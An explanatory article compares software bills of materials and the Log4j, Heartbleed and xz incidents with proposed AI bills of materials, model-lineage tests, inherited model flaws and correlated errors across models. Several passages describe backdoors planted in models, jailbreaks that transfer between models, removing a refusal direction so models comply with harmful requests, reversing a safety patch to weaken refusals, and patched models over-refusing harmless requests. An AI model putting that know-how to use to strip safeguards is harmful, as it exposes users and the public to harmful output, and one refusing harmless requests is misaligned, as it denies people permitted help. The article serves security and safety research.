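A firm that wants to test its model for a hidden trait has to know which base model it started from and which teacher model generated its training data. Similarly, when a flaw is reported in a software library, the owner of a program has to know whether the program uses that library. A software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a program's components, is meant to provide this information. Governments and standards groups are now extending the idea to models and datasets.

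### Finding Log4j in an afternoon

Suppose the firm that sells the bicycle shop its stock-keeping program had supplied an SBOM in December 2021. Cut down to the essentials, it might look like this:

| Component | Version | Producer | Needed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock-keeping program | 4.2 | The software firm | |
| Reporting package | 1.8 | Its only maintainer | Stock-keeping program |
| Search library | 3.1 | The search library's team | Reporting package |
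| log4j-core | 2.14.1 | Apache Software Foundation | Search library |

A real bill of materials has more fields. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US agency wrote with partners from more than a dozen countries, lists 17. Eight describe a component, including its licence, a hash of the file and an identifier that software can look up in vulnerability databases. The other nine describe the bill of materials itself, including its author, its date and the tool that made it.

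When the news about Log4Shell breaks, the shop's owner searches the component lists of her 12 programs. Three contain log4j-core in a version older than 2.15.0, and a fourth contains only log4j-api, which the flaw doesn't affect. The search takes a few minutes, and she spends the rest of the afternoon calling three suppliers instead of 12 and taking the affected programs off the internet. When Apache releases another fix the following week, she searches again with the new version number.

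This works only if the lists are complete. CISA wants the recipient of an SBOM to be able to conclude that a flaw does not affect her if the flawed component is not on the list. But the first version of the minimum elements, from July 2021, asked only for top-level dependencies, because the tools of the time could not do much more. The firm's list could have stopped at the reporting package, and the owner would not have found Log4j on it. Most packages that used Log4j did so indirectly, so top-level lists for those packages would have omitted it. The 2026 version asks for all transitive dependencies.

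### Two formats and a companion statement

Most SBOMs use one of two machine-readable formats, SPDX from the Linux Foundation or CycloneDX from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. CISA dropped a third format, SWID tags, from its list because few people used it.

An SBOM shows that a product contains a flawed component but not whether attackers can exploit the flaw there. The producer can report that in a companion statement called a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange), which gives the status of one flaw in one product. The stock-keeping firm might state that Log4Shell affects version 4.2 and that it is working on a fix. Another supplier might state that its program is unaffected because it never logs text from outside.

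Accurate statements of this kind might have spared users a closer look at up to 92 percent of the Python packages that Alexopoulos and colleagues found pinning a vulnerable dependency, since the packages' own code did not seem to reach the flaw. But users have to trust the supplier, who has an interest in playing down a flaw. The assumption that uncalled code is harmless also fails for a backdoor like the one in xz, which ran even though sshd never called the library.

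### Rules in the United States and Europe

Another US agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, published the 2021 minimum elements, which had seven data fields. CISA circulated a draft revision in August 2025 and published the final version on July 29, 2026. CISA added ten fields and told SBOM authors to distinguish information they do not have from information they are withholding. The final version creates no new legal requirements.

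Six months earlier, the White House budget office had loosened the rules for companies that sell software to the government. Vought's memorandum of January 23, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), makes the head of each agency responsible for the security of its software and hardware. Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) reports that the memorandum cancels two earlier ones and abandons their more standardized, government-wide approach. Suppliers had been vouching for their development practices on a common form. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* quotes the memorandum's criticism that the form imposed "unproven and burdensome" accounting and put compliance ahead of real investment in security.

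Agencies may still require an SBOM by contract. OMB's memorandum advises them to ask for a list of what is running in production when the software is a cloud platform, according to Mondaq's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda*. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) adds that the memorandum refers agencies to CISA's 2025 draft, which the final version has since replaced. A supplier may therefore have to provide a detailed SBOM to some agencies but not to others.

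The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, dated October 23, 2024, requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. The bicycle shop would benefit directly only if the manufacturer also gave the list to customers.

### Why two honest lists can differ

CISA writes that data quality has improved so much since 2021 that recipients can expect an SBOM to be accurate, but it cites no measurements. It also leaves methods of checking accuracy and completeness outside the minimum elements. An author can sign an SBOM, but the signature only proves that nobody has altered the list since it was signed. If the tool that generated the list overlooked a library, the signed list omits it too.

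A tool can generate a bill of materials from the source code before the build or from the finished program afterwards, and the two lists may differ. A list made from OpenSSH's own source code would not have included xz, but one made from Debian's finished package and everything it loads could have. Both lists would have been accurate about what the tool examined. CISA now asks authors to state the stage at which they made the list.

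Copied code also creates gaps, because package managers don't record part of a library that a developer pastes into her program. CISA suggests listing such code as if it were the developer's own renamed copy of the library, but she has to remember copying it. Java developers who merged Log4j with their own code created the same problem for scanners.

Version numbers can also mislead, because Linux distributions add fixes to old versions. A tool that matched an SBOM against a vulnerability database by version number alone would have raised 59 false alarms about the copies of PCRE that Alexopoulos and colleagues checked. Names cause problems too. In *Driving AI Transparency*, a policy memo from a US think tank, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) mention several papers on the difficulty of identifying software consistently.

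In 2022, none of the organizations that the Cyber Safety Review Board interviewed had found Log4j with a component list. This is the best evidence from a real emergency, and it is discouraging. Lists that covered only direct dependencies may partly explain the result. Tools have improved since, but only another flaw as widespread as Log4Shell, or a realistic drill, would show by how much.

### The three incidents with an SBOM

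An SBOM for an office printer could have listed an OpenSSL version such as 1.0.1f before anyone publicly knew about Heartbleed. When the flaw was disclosed on the evening of April 7, 2014, the printer's owner could have used that list to see that the printer contained an affected version. Many owners had no other way to learn that such devices contained OpenSSL. SBOMs might also have helped network operators whose scans had missed machines, but not operators who had no control over the machines.

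Bills of materials could have helped more with Log4Shell, since most companies had to find the library before they could respond. But even with perfect lists, the developers of each layer of software would have had to wait for those of the layer below to publish a fix.

An SBOM would have given false reassurance about xz. It would have listed xz 5.6.1, the newest release, from the project that had always produced it, with a hash that matched the distribution's own file. The minimum elements have no field for a change of maintainer, and such a field would have named someone Lasse Collin trusted. After Freund's announcement, SBOMs would have helped administrators find the affected versions and could have helped Binarly trace the infected container images.

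### Proposals for AI

CISA's 2026 elements apply to AI software but include no special fields for models or training data. For those, CISA refers readers to a list published in May 2026 by the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which is made up of experts from the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies. The list builds on the group's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It has 50 fields in seven groups, although Friedman and Leiserson count 48.

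A flaw can pass from one model to another through the vocabulary, training data, weights or outputs, and the G7 list partly covers each of these routes. A model's description should include its lineage, meaning the models it was fine-tuned or distilled from. A hash identifies the exact weights file. A dataset's entry should cover its origin, how any synthetic data was made, and whether it largely derives from another dataset. The list gives the type of tokenizer as an example of what to record about a model's input.

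Several of these fields are too loosely defined for tracing flaws. Lineage shares a field with the model's abilities and limitations, so one supplier could write "based on Llama" and another could give an exact version. A supplier could give the tokenizer's type as "byte-pair encoding", but most language models use that, so it would not identify the ones that share GPT-2's vocabulary. The list would need a hash of the vocabulary file to identify them.

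More broadly, Friedman and Leiserson ask how the G7 document can serve as a minimum when it says that its minimum elements are not mandatory. They consider fields such as "security controls" and "model input-output properties" open-ended, and complain that the working group did not build the list on input from the companies and developers who would have to use it. They would start with a smaller set of fields that producers can fill in today, combined with a full SBOM for the surrounding software. In its notice *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI also expects the list to change as the technology does.

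Both SPDX and CycloneDX can now describe models, datasets, lineage and licences. In one developer's draft, GitHub's *Minimum Elements*, a CycloneDX file lists a model as a component of type "machine-learning-model" and its training dataset as a component of type "data". An attached model card, a standard page of documentation about a model, describes the training methods.

Adoption of AI bills of materials is at an early stage. Friedman and Leiserson report that several companies sell tools for making them, at least two open-source projects provide such tools, and more than one major contractor claims to make them internally. They give no figure for how many released models have one. Annex IV of the EU's AI Act covers much of the same information, including software components, training datasets and the origin of the data, though the Act does not require an AI bill of materials by name.

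### An entry for the shop's assistant

A useful entry for the model behind the bicycle shop's assistant might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Shop assistant 2.1, with a hash of its weights |
| Fine-tuned from | Base A, version 3, with a hash of its weights |
| Tokenizer | Base A's vocabulary, unchanged, with a hash of the file |
| Dataset 1 | 4,000 conversations with customers, private |
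| Dataset 2 | 20,000 questions about bicycle parts, merged from two public collections |
| Teacher | Model T, which wrote the answers in dataset 2 and was itself fine-tuned from Base A |
| Unknown | Data used to pretrain Base A, withheld by its developer |

The firm uses each line to check a different kind of warning. If researchers publish a list of glitch tokens for Base A's vocabulary, the firm looks at the tokenizer line. If a public collection turns out to give wrong sizes for brake pads, the firm looks at dataset 2, and would need the names of both collections to see whether they share a source. The teacher line has to include the teacher's own base model because hidden preferences pass much more easily between models with the same base, and the name "Model T" alone would not reveal that risk.

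The last line matters too. Someone who learns that attackers planted documents in a public dataset cannot tell from this entry whether Base A was trained on that dataset, but the entry does show that nobody outside Base A's developer knows. If the line were blank, a reader could assume there was nothing to report.

### Checking a declared parent

Model pages on Hugging Face can already name a parent model, but declaring one is voluntary and nobody verifies it. A bill of materials filled in from those pages would have the same gaps. A firm can test whether a model really comes from its declared parent in several ways, depending on its access to the two models.

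Weights give the strongest evidence of a model's parentage, because a fine-tuned model's weights are usually much closer to its parent's than to an unrelated model's. A method called MoTHer links the models with the closest weights and infers which came first from the shape of the weight distribution.

If the weights are private, a firm can compare the models' answers. Model Provenance Testing checks whether two models predict the same next token more often than models known to be unrelated. This can show that two models are related but not which is the parent, because the rate of agreement is the same whichever model is the parent. Knowing the parent matters for tracing a flaw, because a flaw from the parent's training could be in every descendant, while one that first appeared in the child's fine-tuning would not be in the parent.

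In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) infer which model was fine-tuned from which without access to the weights. Their method uses the probabilities that models assign to text. Fine-tuning raises the probability a model assigns to the fine-tuning examples, and models later fine-tuned from it tend to inherit the increase.

For each example, the researchers give a model a question and its correct answer and take the average logarithm of the probability of each token in the answer. Averaged over 100 examples of a task, this shows how well the model fits the task. They then subtract the candidate parent's fit from the model's own and calculate

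score = largest change − the greater of (second-largest change, size of the lowest change)

Suppose someone fine-tuned Base R on mathematics to make model A, then fine-tuned A on translation to make model B. Nobody trained either on summaries. In an idealized case, the changes in fit would be:

| Candidate parent → model | Mathematics | Translation | Summaries | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R → A | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
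| B → A | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| A → B | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| R → B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 |

A true parent differs from its child in one task, so its score is high. A grandparent differs in two, so the second-largest change cancels most of the largest and the score is low. If the supposed parent is really the child, fit falls on the task the real child learned later, and the score is negative. A program then finds the family tree with the highest total score, here R → A → B with 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. The researchers call this version TRACE-Edge. A simpler version, TRACE-Set, lists the tasks on which each model clearly beats the base and looks for a parent whose list is one task shorter.

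### How often the method finds the right parent

Ogawa and colleagues built 25 small family trees from two Llama models and one Qwen model. Each tree had seven or nine models, and nearly all the fine-tuning tasks were ordinary ones such as summarizing articles or translating German. The researchers told each method which model was the base and measured the share of the other models for which it named the right parent:

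| Method | With the training examples | With similar new examples |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE-Set | 84% | 50% |
| TRACE-Edge | 74% | 56% |
| Comparing predicted tokens | 62% | 51% |
| Always naming the base model | 32% | 32% |

The drop in the last column is serious because someone tracing a flaw usually doesn't have the training examples. Without them, TRACE-Edge would identify about three of the six parents correctly in a tree of seven models. For the trees built on the larger Llama model, it identified only 23 percent correctly, which is worse than always naming the base model as the parent. The new examples were still fairly useful for identifying the task a model had learned last, but much less useful for identifying the tasks its ancestors had learned.

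When the researchers did not reveal the base model, they could identify it in 22 of the 25 trees using the training examples and in 15 using new ones. TRACE-Edge's accuracy fell to 71 and 48 percent, respectively.

The method also needs more information than most outsiders have. The investigator must be able to get the probabilities of tokens she chooses from the online service, and she needs a list of every task used for fine-tuning. No model in the family may be missing, and each must have a single parent, which excludes models made by merging several others. These conditions are unlikely to hold for a large family on Hugging Face, where companies keep many fine-tuned models private.

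A company that hires a contractor to fine-tune a model is much better placed to check whether the contractor really started from the agreed base, because it supplied the training examples and knows the tasks. When the weights of all the models are public, a simple comparison of weights works even better. This method found every parent-child link in all of the researchers' trees, and knowing the base model is enough to tell which model in each link is the parent.

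### What a correct entry leaves open

The firm would have to test its model even if every parent were correctly recorded. Ogawa and colleagues write that a parent's vulnerabilities spread to its children, but they cite tests by Tan and colleagues in which many prompts that defeated a base model failed on its fine-tuned versions. A shared tokenizer doesn't establish that two models have the same flaws either, since models with the same vocabulary can have very different numbers of glitch tokens.

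A supplier of ordinary software can sometimes justify a VEX statement by showing that the product never calls the broken function. With a fine-tuned model, the supplier would have to try the attack many times with different system prompts, and could report only how often it succeeded.

A buyer also cannot rely on what a model's bill of materials leaves out. A software owner who sees no Log4j on a complete SBOM can stop worrying about Log4Shell. But attack prompts built using one model sometimes work on models from unrelated families, whose bills of materials would not mention the first model.

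## Where the comparison with software breaks down

Code and model weights differ in ways that affect how flaws spread and how people repair them. Some differences make inherited flaws less dangerous in models, and others make them harder to find or remove.

### Copies that change

Every copy of the OpenSSL 1.0.1f source code lacks the same length check. A developer can build the library without the heartbeat feature, but using the library doesn't change the faulty code. Fine-tuning a model, however, changes the weights that produce its flaws, so an inherited flaw may persist, weaken or vanish.

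*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared public fine-tuned models with their base models on 15 standard tests, scored from 0 to 100. One fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B scored 14.2 points lower than its base on refusing harmful requests, while another scored 6.2 points higher. A fine-tuned version of Qwen3 1.7B gained 18.5 points on refusing harmful requests but lost 29.7 on answering harmless questions, so it may have become more likely to refuse any request, harmful or not.

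Some fine-tuned models lose an inherited flaw without anyone trying to remove it, which does not happen to an unpatched library. But the owner of a fine-tuned model has to test it to find out whether the flaw is gone.

### Flaws that work some of the time

An exploit for a software flaw usually works every time on a given version, or not at all. (Heartbleed was a partial exception, since attackers could not choose which part of the memory they received.) A language model's output is normally partly random, so the same attack prompt can work once and fail the next time.

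Suppose a certain prompt makes the bicycle shop's assistant reveal another customer's address on 5 percent of attempts. A customer who types it once by accident will probably see nothing unusual, but the low success rate does little to stop an attacker who can keep trying. It also means that testers need more attempts to find the flaw. A tester who tries the prompt 20 times still has about a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) of seeing no leak and wrongly concluding that the assistant is safe.

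### Faulty lines and faulty weights

The fix for Heartbleed compares two lengths, and a programmer can read it in a few seconds. An AI model has no comparable line of code to correct, because its behaviour depends on many weights at once, and most of those weights also help it do other things.

Researchers can still roughly locate some behaviours in a model. A 2024 study by Arditi and others found that refusal in chat models depends largely on one direction in the model's internal representation of a text. When the researchers removed that direction, some Qwen models complied with up to about 80 percent of harmful requests. Later studies found that refusal involves several directions, and that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal.

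Fine-tuning can also change a model's refusal direction. Han and Takahashi measured the cosine between each base model's refusal direction and those of its fine-tuned versions, which is 1 if the two directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. It ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 for versions of Llama 3.2 1B. Models with a cosine close to 1 did not always keep their base's scores, so the measurement can't replace testing.

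Researchers can find a direction only if they have examples of requests that a model refuses and requests that it answers. They have no such examples for a trigger that nobody knows about. The AI system that found old flaws in OpenSSL could analyse the library's source code, but a model's weights come with no readable source, which makes inherited flaws worse in models than in software.

### From discovery to repair

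Suppose somebody finds a flaw in the library that decodes the bank's messages, and somebody else finds one in Base A, the model behind the shop's assistant:

| Step | Decoding library | Base A |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A researcher finds the faulty line | A researcher finds a prompt that works on some share of attempts |
| Finding affected products | Owners search their component lists | Owners look up their base model, then test their own versions |
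| Correction | The maintainer changes a few lines | The developer trains Base A further or trains a replacement |
| Passing it on | The payment module accepts the new version, and the shop rebuilds its website | The firm fine-tunes the corrected base on its own data again |
| Checking | The shop runs its usual tests | The firm repeats its ability tests and tries the attack many times |

Software and model repairs differ most in how a correction reaches the products that depend on it. A package manager can install a repaired library without changing an application's own code. Correcting a base model doesn't fix an assistant already fine-tuned from it, because the assistant's weights are a separate, altered copy of the old ones. The firm would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected model, which it may be unable to do if it has lost the training data or the contractor who did the work.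 A new vocabulary wouldn't help either, since a table of replacements for glitch tokens works only with the weights it was made for.

Several groups have tried to make repairs that many fine-tuned models can share. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a small learned patch, which developers can distribute separately, in front of the user's input. *SafeGene* (2026) produces a reusable addition to the weights for one model family, but someone has to adjust its strength for each model. With *TRACE* (2026), a provider uses its own data to train one patch for each base model, then adds that patch to the weights of every customer's fine-tuned version without further adjustment.

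Han and Takahashi's Safety Direction Adapter needs no training. They take a base model that already refuses harmful requests and average its internal representations of harmful prompts and of harmless ones. The difference between the averages, scaled to a length of 1, gives a direction v. The patch then changes the weights in certain layers so that

new output = old output + λ × (old output · v) × v

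The product in brackets measures how far a layer's output already points along v. With λ at 0.2, an output that reaches 5 units along v now reaches 6, and the part at right angles to v stays the same. The researchers calculate a separate v for each block of layers. This takes one or two minutes on a single graphics processor for a small model, and they can then add the same patch to every fine-tuned version of that base model.

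They tried it on 20 models from four families. The table shows the average change in score, in points:

| Base model | Versions patched | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing help with cyberattacks | Answering harmless requests | General ability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4 | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 | +2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
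| Qwen3.5 27B | 4 | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 | −0.4 |

The patch made models in all four families safer on average, but it also made the larger models refuse more harmless requests. It lowered the overall score of three of the eight Llama 3.2 models, though the average for the eight rose by 2.3 points. An earlier method, RESTA, raised that average by the same amount and made the models slightly more likely to answer harmless requests.

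The eight Llama models had lost an average of 4.2 points compared with their base, and the patch recovered about 55 percent of that loss. But one of the eight is the raw model from before Meta's safety training, not a fine-tuned version, and it had the largest gap, 15.5 points. Without it, the average loss would be about 2.6 points.

The size of the gains is also uncertain. Three AI models judged the answers, and all three agreed on only 22.4 percent of them. For some groups of models, relying on one judge instead of the majority turned the gain on harmful requests into a loss. The researchers did not test the patched models against jailbreaks optimized to defeat them. They also warn that someone could reverse the sign of the patch to weaken a model's refusals.

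These methods all restore safety that a model lost during fine-tuning. If Base A itself has a flaw, a patch calculated from Base A is unlikely to remove it. Han and Takahashi mention two other methods, Mudjacking and Patcher, for repairing planted backdoors after release, but both require a failure that is already known.

A company that hosts a model can fix a flaw much more easily than one that has published the weights. It can replace the model or add a filter on its own servers, and every customer gets the change with the next request. OpenAI seems to have fixed ChatGPT's first known glitch tokens for everybody at once. No chain of maintainers had to approve new versions, whereas the stock-keeping program's suppliers had to do so after Log4Shell.

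Hosting can therefore make repair faster for models than for most software, but a harmful change would reach all the customers just as quickly. A provider that also hosts customers' fine-tuned versions could patch them all in one day, as *TRACE* proposes. It should test each one, though, because the same adapter made three of Han and Takahashi's eight Llama models worse. The provider can't change weights that people have downloaded, or student models that other companies have trained on its models' answers.

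### What an attacker gains

Log4Shell let attackers run code with the permissions of the program that used Log4j. A flaw in a model only changes what the model produces, and the harm depends on how that output is used. A jailbreak of the shop's assistant may produce an embarrassing or dangerous reply if the assistant can only answer questions, but it can also cost the shop money if the assistant can order parts and issue refunds.

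The shop can limit this harm before anyone finds a flaw, for instance by requiring a person to approve refunds. Programmers isolate risky libraries for the same reason, but limiting a model's permissions is often easier than separating a library from the program around it. This advantage shrinks as companies give models more access. An agent that runs commands on a computer, like those in Hu and colleagues' backdoor tests, can do as much damage as a compromised library.

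### Independent programs with the same mistakes

Products that used a different TLS library escaped Heartbleed. Choosing a model from another developer may not give a company the same protection, because programs and models can make the same mistakes even if their makers never worked together.

Engineers once hoped to make software more reliable through N-version programming, in which several teams each write their own version of a program and the system uses the majority result. If two versions each fail in one case in a thousand and their failures are independent, both will fail in only one case in a million.

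*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. They accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests, then ran all 27 on a million random cases.

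Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time, including six that never failed. But in 1,255 cases, at least two programs failed together. Given their individual failure rates, independent programs would have done so in about 126 cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct.

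The programs were short, most of the students had little professional experience, and all of them worked on the same problem. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Some supporters of the technique attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of describing it inaccurately.

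Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 tests. In a million cases, at least two programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected. (They write that 24 of the original programs had failures, but Knight and Leveson's own table shows 21.)

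In each language, two or more programs failed together in 419 cases. These must have been almost the same cases in all three languages, because the combined total was only 429. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle containing them.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one very bad program accounted for 56 percent of all failures, so part of the improvement came from outvoting it. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, that share dropped below 30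 percent.

### The same wrong answers from different companies

Models also agree on wrong answers when they answer questions directly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on the first leaderboard and 42.3 percent on the second. Random choices would have matched 33 percent and 12.7 percent of the time, respectively.

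On the second leaderboard, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher when models had the same developer and about 8 points higher when they had the same architecture. For models of average accuracy that shared neither, agreement was roughly 40 percent by the researchers' calculation. Most of the excess agreement therefore appeared even between models with no declared connection. This excess was greater among more accurate models, so choosing the best models from several companies may give less variety than choosing weaker ones.

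Two models can agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict even without shared training, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) adjusts for this by estimating how strongly each question's wrong answers attract other models. But for someone who relies on two models to check each other, it makes no difference whether the models agree on a wrong answer because of shared training or because the answer is tempting.

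Correlated errors quickly reduce the value of asking more models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models to estimate quantities and found an average correlation of 0.591 between the errors of different models. If N answers have errors with a correlation of r, averaging them is only as good as averaging this many independent answers:

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r)

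For 30 answers, that is 30 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.591), or about 1.65.

Even correlations between pairs of models can understate how often a whole group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics questions to 67 language models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 5.2 percent of the questions, while a statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 percent. That result rests on only 17 questions, and a wrong answer in the official key would also count as a failure by every model.

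AI models vary in how much their errors overlap. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks, although the errors of eight other models had an average correlation of 0.90. A company that wants a second opinion from another model should therefore measure how often the two models fail together on its own questions.

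None of these studies proves that the models had nothing in common. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that different company names are weak evidence that models are independent, since companies train on overlapping public text and sometimes start from the same base models. Kim and colleagues found one model from Google and one from the company Writer that chose the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two, so either the models reached the same mistakes separately or someone did not disclose a connection.

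Correlated errors make the problem worse for models, because changing suppliers removes fewer failures than one would expect from a list of components. But these errors are ordinary mistakes, and a backdoor planted in one company's weights would not appear in a separately trained model unless that model had also been trained on the planted data or on the first model's answers.

### What the comparison still predicts

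The comparison with software works best for things developers copy unchanged, such as the unsafe pickle format. Flaws in these should spread and disappear much as they do in software, and owners should be able to find them by comparing files.

The comparison with software predicts that fine-tuned models are more likely to have the learned flaws of their base model. For example, a jailbreak published for a popular base model should work more often on its fine-tuned versions than on unrelated models, though many of those versions will resist it, as they did in Tan and colleagues' tests. A planted behaviour may persist more often, as one did in Hu and colleagues' largest model.

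Old copies of a base model should also remain in use for years after its developer corrects it, as old copies of Log4j did. They may last longer than Log4j's, because no package manager can install the correction in a fine-tuned model. Customers of a hosted model, however, could have it the same day. A survey could test this prediction by counting how many public fine-tuned models still descend from the uncorrected version a year later. The prediction would be wrong if most owners had already moved to the corrected one.
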